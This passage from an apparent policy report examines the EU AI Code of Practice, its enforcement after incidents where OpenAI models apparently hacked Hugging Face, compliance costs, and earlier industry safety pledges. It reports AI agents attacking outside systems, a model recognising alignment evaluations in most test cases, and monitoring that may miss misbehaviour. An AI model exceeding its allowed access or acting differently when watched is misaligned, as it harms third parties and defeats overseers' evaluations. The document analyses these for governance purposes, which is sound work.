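The reporting rules also depend on the developer knowing what its models are doing. A five-day deadline does not help much if it starts only when somebody else notices an incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, and outsiders discovered the wiki.

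The incidents also raise doubts about the risk assessments. The code requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control, so both companies should have considered how a model under test might reach the internet. Similar failures at two leading signatories within a few months suggest that both had underestimated this risk, although even a careful assessment can miss a configuration error.

### What the companies changed

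The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped developing and testing its most advanced models for two weeks, strengthened security and monitored its models more strictly. After the wiki case, OpenAI also promised to publish a framework for disclosing such incidents.

A two-week halt is expensive for a developer competing with its rivals, so OpenAI evidently took the problem seriously, but it is much less clear that the code was the reason. The company had attacked a well-known platform, the story was on front pages, and customers would have wanted reassurance in any case. The code does require a signatory to reconsider its risk assessment after a serious incident, and this may have influenced what OpenAI did during the halt. Showing that it did would require the updated model report, which only the AI Office can see.

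### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's tone hardened after the wiki case. On 11 September, Regnier told reporters it was time for the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). By 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX was reporting the Commission's demand for information about the attacks (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The Commission's panel of scientific advisers also held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October.

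In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), its spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. These are sensible questions, but the first two are basic, and the Commission was still trying to find out how many incidents had occurred four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

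Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the two companies' replies.

Any case would have to deal with the Act's research exemption. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting duty. The model that OpenAI mainly blamed was unreleased, but the small-business association DIGITAL SME points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

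The second argument seems more promising, because it does not depend on which model caused most of the damage. A company that sells Sol in Europe has to assess Sol's risks, and Sol's part in an attack is evidence of what Sol can do, wherever the attack started. The companies could also object that the Commission had no power to fine them when the incidents happened, although the duties already applied.

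### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The clearest independent check on a signatory's safety claims in 2026 came from outside the EU's system. In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions.

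METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

This disagreement matters for predicting the risk from later models. If safeguards keep the risk low, the next model should also be safe as long as its safeguards work. If the risk is low because the current model has limited ability, it will rise with each more capable model, and a report that was correct in July could be badly wrong a year later.

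METR also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was not assessing compliance with the code, but its finding is relevant to the code's publication rules, which let companies leave sensitive details out of their summaries. Such a summary may give readers too favourable a view even if every sentence in it is true.

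### What the AI Office can check

The AI Office receives fuller documents than the public does, so its ability to test the claims in them matters a great deal. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

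If the safety chapter applies to 5 to 15 companies, as its chairs expected, forty people works out to roughly three to eight per company. That is enough to read a model report closely and ask good questions about it, but not to repeat a developer's tests for every risk and every new model, especially as the same people also write guidance and investigate incidents.

The Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and it appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission announced in August 2026 that the Office had also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had asked for a year earlier. Outsiders were the first to notice two of the summer's incidents, so this channel could prove as useful as the formal reports.

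The Office has strong legal powers to test models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand every level of access that a developer's own employees have, including access to a model's parameters and source code. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see the Office's tests and prepare its next model for them. When the European Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous twelve months.

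However, the Office must consult the board of member states before an evaluation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Office can test a model to check compliance only if written information has proved insufficient. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk. The insufficient documents from OpenAI and Anthropic may justify a compliance test, and the incidents look like a good reason for a test for systemic risk.

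Access also does not guarantee a reliable result. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the Office could have complete access and still get a misleading answer. Küsters raises a related problem about monitoring in normal use. A reviewer may be able to spot trouble in the record of one agent's work, but raising an alarm in time is a very different task when there are millions of records.

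### Dialogue or penalties

The Commission regards dialogue as its "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a fallback for when dialogue is not enough. There is a good case for this, because the code's terms are loose, many companies were applying them for the first time, and a developer that trusts the Office may admit to a problem it would hide if it feared punishment. Most of the relevant developers have signed, so the Commission can reasonably expect cooperation. Imposing a fine is also slow, because the Commission must first present preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond, and the company can then challenge the fine in court.

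In an open letter in November 2026, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement of the Act and the code, as Uuk reports. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to develop the capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

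The letter's point about verification is stronger than its point about penalties. A developer could use 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model but report 9 × 10^24, so that the model appears to fall just below the threshold for systemic risk. The threat of fines will not deter the developer if nobody can find out the real number. To learn it, the Office would need a whistleblower or records from the data centre.

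The events of the autumn do support the critics. The Office tried dialogue first with OpenAI and Anthropic, but considered the resulting documents inadequate. This suggests that cooperation works less well once a company has something to lose by being open. It doesn't show that the year of dialogue was wasted, since the Office probably needed it to learn which questions to ask.

Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage and early evidence of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. In less urgent cases, it has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). For an infringement in July 2026, the limit would be July 2031, and an investigation restarts the five-year period. By 2031, the company would have long since replaced the model it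 was being fined for.

### Which changes came from the code

Safety frameworks are the most visible practice that the code requires, but the code did little to bring them about. Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs years earlier, and other companies had promised them at the Seoul summit. The code also deserves little credit for most public reports on new models. It did add an outside reader, who gets the full framework, later versions and an explanation of each change. This makes it harder for a company to relax its own rules quietly, although the public may not learn that it tried.

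The confidential model report is probably the code's most distinctive contribution. The Act requires documentation, but without the code a company would have had more freedom to decide what to write about its safety decisions and when to send it. Even for this report, the evidence is about procedure, and nobody has yet pointed to a release that a signatory delayed or a safeguard that it added because of what it had to tell the AI Office.

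Incident reporting has had mixed results. OpenAI reported both the attack on Hugging Face and the wiki incident to the Commission, which it would have had less reason to do in 2024. But the public learned of both incidents from the victim or from researchers.

Outside evaluation is becoming more common, but it will be especially hard to tell why. The code has called for it since 2025, but the incidents, the companies' own plans and new American commitments on external auditors also encourage it.

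Meta, which refused to sign the code, also had a hacking incident involving one of its models, according to Borak. Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign could help show whether signatories are safer, but so far there are only three companies to compare, which is far too few. Meta may also have run fewer tests of this kind or noticed fewer of the failures.

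## What the EU code costs developers and whether it slows them

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final code came out, about 50 European companies and associations asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. Their letter, quoted in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, called EU rules "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex" and warned that they endangered both European AI developers and other industries' use of AI. The Commission refused the next day, according to the IAPP.

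The letter covered both the code, whose final text was not yet public, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems, as Kroet reported. Many of the companies behind the letter, such as Airbus and Carrefour, are better known for using AI than for developing it. Two that do develop models, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, later signed the code.

### The argument that the code holds back innovation

The argument that the code is costly and slows developers rests on three claims. First, much of the compliance work is the same for every developer, so a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, while a start-up has to take the money from research. Second, where the terms are unclear, a cautious company delays its European release until its lawyers are satisfied. Third, once a code prescribes a procedure, companies keep following it even after researchers have found a better one, because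 departing from it invites questions.

Twelve digital associations complained that the third draft's reporting duties were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought small businesses might struggle to make sense of the long second draft. Google signed the code but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that slower approvals and exposed trade secrets could chill the development and deployment of models in Europe.

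The complaint about detailed procedures comes mainly from CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Its statement *AI Act* (2025), issued the day the code came out, calls the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and gives external evaluations as an example.

### What compliance costs

The code does not estimate the cost of complying with it. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that estimate is for a high-risk AI system, not a general-purpose model.

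The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a more relevant estimate. The nonprofit, which wanted stricter rules, made the estimate before the code existed, based on the European Parliament's version of the Act. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The table adds up the cost of these items and compares the total with the investment needed to build a model, including the chips.

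| Operations used in training | Investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.3% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.4% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The compliance cost rises by about 70% from the smallest model in the table to the largest, while the investment rises more than thirtyfold. This supports the argument that fixed costs favour large firms. But the smallest model is well below the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so its developer would normally be exempt from the safety duties.

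These figures can be adapted to Heron, the model from the invented developer Norda, if Norda used about 10^25 operations to train it. For a model of that size, The Future Society estimates €483,000 for the developer's own tests, €138,000 for outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The code requires outside evaluation of each systemic risk, so I assume four evaluations at €138,000 each. The total is then about €1.4 million, or 0.6% of the €234 million investment.

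That percentage understates the code's burden on some companies, because a developer can rent its chips or use them for several models. Training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If Norda spent €30 million on training, compliance would add almost 5%. The estimate also leaves out the code's cybersecurity measures, incident reports and six-monthly updates. If the real cost were five times the estimate, Norda would pay €7 million, which is 3% of the full investment but 23% of the training cost. Google could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to.

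Brundage's estimate was similarly modest. He thought that a company already managing its major risks would need at most one more program manager, one lawyer and one engineer. At The Future Society's San Francisco salaries, they would cost about €825,000 a year. That is under 0.2% of revenue for a company with €500 million in annual revenue, but 4% for one with €20 million. The smaller company is also less likely to have a safety team they could join.

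Brundage made an exception for one target in the second draft, which set the engineering hours spent on testing the riskiest models at 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest project outside safety. He thought the target could force companies to nearly double their engineering staff. The chairs dropped the target from the third draft along with the other numerical targets.

A delay could easily cost more than the staff. If Norda expects Heron to earn €100 million in its first year, each week of delay postpones almost €2 million of revenue, which is more than the whole €1.4 million.

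### How many companies bear the cost

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. They came from 12 developers, which fits the chairs' assumption that the safety chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Mistral was the only one of the 12 based in the EU.

Hardly any small European developers were within the safety chapter's scope, so it cannot have hurt many of them directly. It could still discourage a company from training a model large enough to be covered, and a list of existing models would not show that effect.

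The number of models in scope will probably grow a lot. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI forecast, projects between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. At the 2025 average of 2.75 models per developer, that would be roughly 37 to 111 developers. There may be fewer, since the companies already in scope will release more models. But cheaper computing will also bring in newcomers with smaller budgets, and the same fixed cost would be a larger share of their spending.

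The chairs anticipated this problem. In the statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold, or to give developers a quick way to show that a model above it is not among the most advanced. Either change would help small firms more than shortening the reports would.

### Releases delayed or withheld in Europe

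The best evidence on delays is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or never arrived, compared with 7% for the UK. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 cases across the two markets, and attributed 56 mainly to regulation.

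Data protection law was the main regulatory cause, especially its limits on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release. The UK has similar data protection law, and GovAI attributed the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models.

The delays also became less common. In the first five months of 2026, when the code had been out for at least half a year, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU. Some models went only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

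This is good evidence that the code had not caused widespread late releases by May 2026, but it has two limitations. The data end before the Commission could enforce the Act, and a developer now has more to lose by releasing a model before its assessment is ready. GovAI also measured delays relative to the United States, so if a developer postponed a release everywhere to finish its risk assessment, the data would not show the delay.

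Public debate often mixes up the effects of different laws. Kroet listed the AI Act and its codes among the reasons for late launches in Europe, but the list of affected products began with iPhone Mirroring, which is not a general-purpose AI model. Apple withheld its Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU in 2026 because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, according to TechRound.

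The data protection cases still support part of the industry's argument, because they suggest that companies do hold back models when they cannot tell how a law applies, and that clearer guidance helps. In June 2025, CCIA Europe (2025) complained that the code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for summarising training data were all missing less than two months before the Act's duties took effect. The complaint was reasonable, since the guidelines appeared only on 18 July, fifteen days before the deadline.

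Small developers need this guidance too. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examined how people refer to the Act on Hugging Face, calls for documentation templates, automated checks and clearer guidance on whom the Act covers.

### Whether the code freezes methods

The industry's demands for clarity and flexibility are hard to satisfy together. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, an article from CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project, asks for "far greater precision" in the third draft but also objects to "highly prescriptive measures" on setting up evaluation teams. Both complaints can be fair, since a code can dictate how to organise a team without making clear which results are good enough. But a more exact rule would usually make methods harder to change.

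The final safety chapter is mostly flexible. One of its recitals recognises that a developer may find a more efficient method that is at least as safe, and says such methods merit "consideration for wider adoption". But the developer has to demonstrate that its method is as good, so a cautious legal department may prefer the one in the code.

The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years. Brundage thought it should change much more often. He proposed quarterly updates, with companies free to follow a version up to one quarter old, and a presumption in favour of simplifying the text, because rules tend to grow. But each revision costs money, and a small company would have to read four new versions a year. Frequent guidance on a few outdated tests would probably be cheaper for everyone.

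His more serious worry was that badly aimed paperwork could give safety "a bad name within companies" and distract employees from more pressing risks. An engineer who spends a week rewriting an existing safety report in the EU's format has less time to look for flaws in the next model. The final chapter partly addresses this problem by letting a developer refer to reports it has already sent to the AI Office and cover several closely related models in one report.

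### What signing saves and who gets simpler terms

Supporters of the code reply that developers have to comply with the AI Act anyway, so the cost of following the code should be compared with the cost of complying without it. Norda, for instance, does not have to write a gap analysis like Vesla's. In a European Policy Centre policy brief, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) argue that the code reduces paperwork and makes compliance easier for companies.

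A common format can also reduce the work of answering customers' questions. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Suppose 50 companies build products on Heron and each sends Norda its own questionnaire. If each took ten hours to answer, Norda would spend 500 hours on them. If the standard form took 100 hours to fill in and one hour to adapt for each customer, Norda would spend only 150. These numbers are invented, and I have found no measurement of the real saving.

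CCIA Europe argues instead that signing puts companies at a disadvantage because the code demands more than the Act. This could be true of outside evaluation if the AI Office accepts internal tests like Vesla's in its place. But another industry group, the software association BSA (2025), welcomed the final text as "more flexible and therefore workable" and praised its protection of trade secrets, though it still had concerns about some provisions.

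Small and medium-sized signatories can give less detail in their model reports and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring after release. These concessions are useful, but a small company still has the largest costs, which are testing its model and paying outside evaluators. Many small firms would rather follow a harmonised standard, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), but until one covers these duties, the code is the nearest substitute.

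Simpler terms for small firms also reduce safety. Brundage objected that the second draft was much more lenient towards small companies and open-source models for no clear safety reason. A dangerous model is just as dangerous if a company with 40 employees made it. He suggested that outside assessors could join a small company for a week every few months and write up its compliance. This would reduce the company's paperwork without lowering the standard, although someone would have to pay the assessors.

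### Recording existing practice or going beyond it

A code that mostly records what leading developers already do costs them little but adds little safety. A more demanding code could add more safety, but it costs more and gives companies a reason not to sign. A comparison with practice in mid-2025 shows that the EU code combines the two. The comparison draws mainly on Brundage and on Henry Papadatos, who commented on the drafts and wrote *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

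| What the code asks for | Practice when the code came out |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Common among leading developers, though several companies had none |
| A report on each model | Many developers published reports covering much of the same ground |
| Attention to all four compulsory risks | No company's framework fully covered all four |
| An estimate of how likely and severe the harm is | Developers usually just compared test results with a threshold |
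| Independent evaluation of each systemic risk | Developers decided whether to use outsiders |

The first two rows mostly describe what developers already do, and the other three go further. Independent evaluation is probably the most valuable addition, though the industry's complaints suggest it is also the least welcome. The exemption for "similarly safe" models reduces the burden, but Torchio and Goodger point out that companies want each new release to stand out from the last. If so, few flagship models will qualify for the exemption.

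Even the first two rows can improve safety, because developers' practices were uneven. The 2025 comparison of safety frameworks showed that most developers could have improved a lot by copying their competitors. A code can therefore require a lot of most developers without including anything untried. But the companies with the most to change also have the most reason not to sign. Meta did not sign, and Papadatos noted that its framework left out loss of control entirely. Anthropic did sign, however, even though its framework left out manipulation.

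This dilemma is less severe for the code than for a pledge, because the Act still requires a company that refuses to sign to assess and reduce its risks. The drafters could therefore go somewhat beyond existing practice and still keep most of the leading Western developers as signatories. The final text was also weaker than earlier drafts in several places. Benifei, the member of Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, told Andrews that providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the code.

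Each developer still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and this is where the code stays closest to existing practice. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. No one can yet measure the risks of AI models that precisely, so a similar limit might block safe models or let dangerous ones through. Such a limit would also be far more expensive for developers than anything now in the code. An extra evaluation might cost Norda €138,000, but a fixed limit that kept Heron off the market for a year would cost it €100 million in revenue.

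## The White House, Seoul and G7 pledges of 2023 and 2024

No statute backed the pledges that developers made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, or the code of conduct that the G7 governments published in between. By contrast, a developer that refuses to sign the EU code still has to obey the AI Act. The main legal risk of breaking a pledge was indirect, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public claim about safety testing might count as deception. Otherwise, companies risked little more than bad publicity.

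### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored all 16 companies on the public evidence that they had kept each promise.

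| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test systems before release, partly with independent experts | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers | 53% |
| Protect the parameters (or weights) of unreleased models | 17% or 23% |
| Help outsiders find and report flaws | 34% |
| Develop ways to mark AI-generated content | 92% |
| Publicly report what systems can do, their limits and their appropriate uses | 64% |
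| Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

The July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company whose next model only matched GPT-4 could say the promises did not apply to it. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model at the time.

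Some of the White House promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). The companies agreed to keep the promises until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The Biden administration also said it would issue an executive order and pursue legislation, which gave companies some reason to expect binding rules. Donald Trump's administration rescinded the order in 2025, which left the promises in place but gave companies much less reason to expect such rules.

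### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. For example, they split the promise on reporting flaws into whether a company offered rewards for finding weaknesses and whether its existing reward programme covered AI. They then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

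The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Some of the points were easy to earn. Fourteen of the 16 companies got a full score for marking AI-generated content, but eight of the 16 had no such content to mark because they did not develop audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84%. Every company got a point for joining a forum on safety, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Every company also reported what its models could do, which it would want to tell customers anyway.

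On the harder indicators, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their adversarial testing covered all the risks named in the commitments, including biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

Protecting model parameters had the lowest average score. The study's abstract gives 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero, while its detailed results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the abstract and full marks in the detailed results. Either figure is the lowest, since the next-lowest average was 34%.

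### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or kept it and said nothing. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

Companies can most easily defend their silence when it concerns security. A company that stores its parameters on isolated computers and screens its staff could reasonably decide not to describe these measures, since the description might help a thief. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to score 67% on the security promise, so the other companies could probably have disclosed something without making theft easier.

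A company can also score zero because the promise did not fit its business. Some signatories mostly use other developers' models and have few model weights of their own to protect. Other companies scored zero because they described their conduct too vaguely. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment did not define "protecting children".

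### Whether the promises changed anything

The scores describe what companies could show at the end of 2024, but they do not measure how much the promises changed what companies did. The study has no scores from before July 2023 for comparison. Its automated search also covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that began six months before the first signatures could earn a point.

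Comparing groups of signatories does not solve the problem. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Two months can hardly explain such a large gap. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may help its members keep their promises, but they are also large developers with the staff to test models and write reports.

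The study recommends more precise promises, adapted to what each company does, and a public report from each signatory six months after signing. The report would be especially useful if it included what the company had done before it signed. Anthropic already publishes a page listing the steps it has taken on each of its commitments. This makes checking easier, but the company still decides whether it has done enough.

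### The G7 code of conduct

In October 2023, the G7 group of large industrial democracies published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, named after Hiroshima, which hosted that year's summit. Its 11 commitments cover many of the same topics as the White House promises, including risk management, security, data protection and public reporting. Google was among the companies that committed to follow it, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). But Wang and colleagues point out that companies have not signed the code as they signed some national commitments, so it is less clear which companies have promised what.

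The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a voluntary reporting scheme for the code since 2025. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover how the organisation assesses risks, secures its systems, handles incidents, marks AI-generated content and supports safety research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies have taken part.

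A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, and a company that skips a question leaves a visible gap. But the OECD does not audit the answers. A company could describe a thorough testing process that its staff rarely follow, and readers could not tell from the report.

### The Seoul deadline

The promise made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was easier to check because it required companies to publish a document by a set date. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed up, as well as American companies that had already made pledges to the White House.

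In its framework, each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how it had chosen them. It also had to describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They could change their approach later, but promised to publish their reasons.

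Four more companies joined before the Paris summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records what the 20 signatories did:

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something else | IBM, a summary of its existing practices; Samsung, a framework for AI on its devices |
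| Published neither | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 companies therefore had a framework by around the time of the summit, if we count xAI's, which was only a draft when published in February 2025 and was replaced in August. Months after the summit, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the six companies in the last row had still published nothing. Missing the deadline had no formal consequence. Mistral has since signed the EU code, so it must give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk.

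The Seoul promise probably caused some companies to write frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit, but the other nine frameworks came afterwards, several of them from companies that had shown little sign of writing one. This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House scores, because the Seoul signatories promised a document that most of them did not have.

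### What the frameworks commit companies to

Companies could meet the deadline by publishing a framework of any quality. In a later version of the comparison described earlier, Stelling and colleagues give the twelve frameworks a median score of 18%, with Anthropic's the highest at 34%.

The frameworks are weakest on the points emphasized most in the Seoul text. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without defining them. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they planned to do. Companies also often qualified their promises to pause with phrases such as "may consider" rather than committing definitely.

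Some thresholds also depend on what competitors do. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a particular threat. If a rival had already released a model that could break into a well-protected company network, Meta could release one with the same ability without crossing its threshold. This makes some sense for a single company, since holding back its own model would prevent little harm. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

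The companies scored low against criteria inspired by industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The study also scores what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a short framework could score badly. SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced the study, also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as the leading model on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports, and had made similar promises under the G7 code and at Seoul.

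On 2 April, Google told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". A short model card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in hacking ability. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

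Google replied that it was keeping its promises, including those made at Seoul, and that the model had undergone "rigorous safety checks", some of them by outside testers. Earlier, the head of product for Gemini had said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the model was ready for full launch. That explanation is weak because, according to TIME, Google had already made the model available to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

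The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model, so it is less clear than the letter suggests that Google broke its pledge on timing. However, a report that arrives a month late is much less useful to people who have been using the model in the meantime. Google had a weaker defence on outside testing. The companies had promised at Seoul to explain how governments and others took part in assessing their models, but Google at first did not answer when journalists asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested this one. It later told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

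Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to give the UK institute access before release, but three had reportedly not done so by the following April, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Other developers also published late or not at all. OpenAI published a safety report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after the tool's release. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI had stronger ones. When a pledge covers only a company's most advanced models, the company decides which models qualify. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report by the end of August.

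None of these companies faced a penalty. In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google to set a timetable for its reports and to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Both changes would have made the promise easier to enforce, but Google did not have to accept them. The British government had talked of requiring companies to share their safety tests, but it had delayed its plans for a law.

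### Frameworks that became weaker

Companies can rewrite the frameworks they publish. Stelling and colleagues tracked the changes xAI and Google DeepMind made to theirs in 2025 and found that both had weakened some of their commitments without clearly explaining why.

xAI's February draft promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI only "may" give outsiders more information. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4, released in between, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI could fairly say that it had never adopted the draft as its final policy, but removing a limit soon after a model has passed it defeats the purpose of setting one in advance.

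Google DeepMind's changes were less dramatic. One of its thresholds had applied to a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace. The new version compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no figure. The company also replaced the names of three internal safety bodies with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider competitors' models when deciding whether a risk was acceptable.

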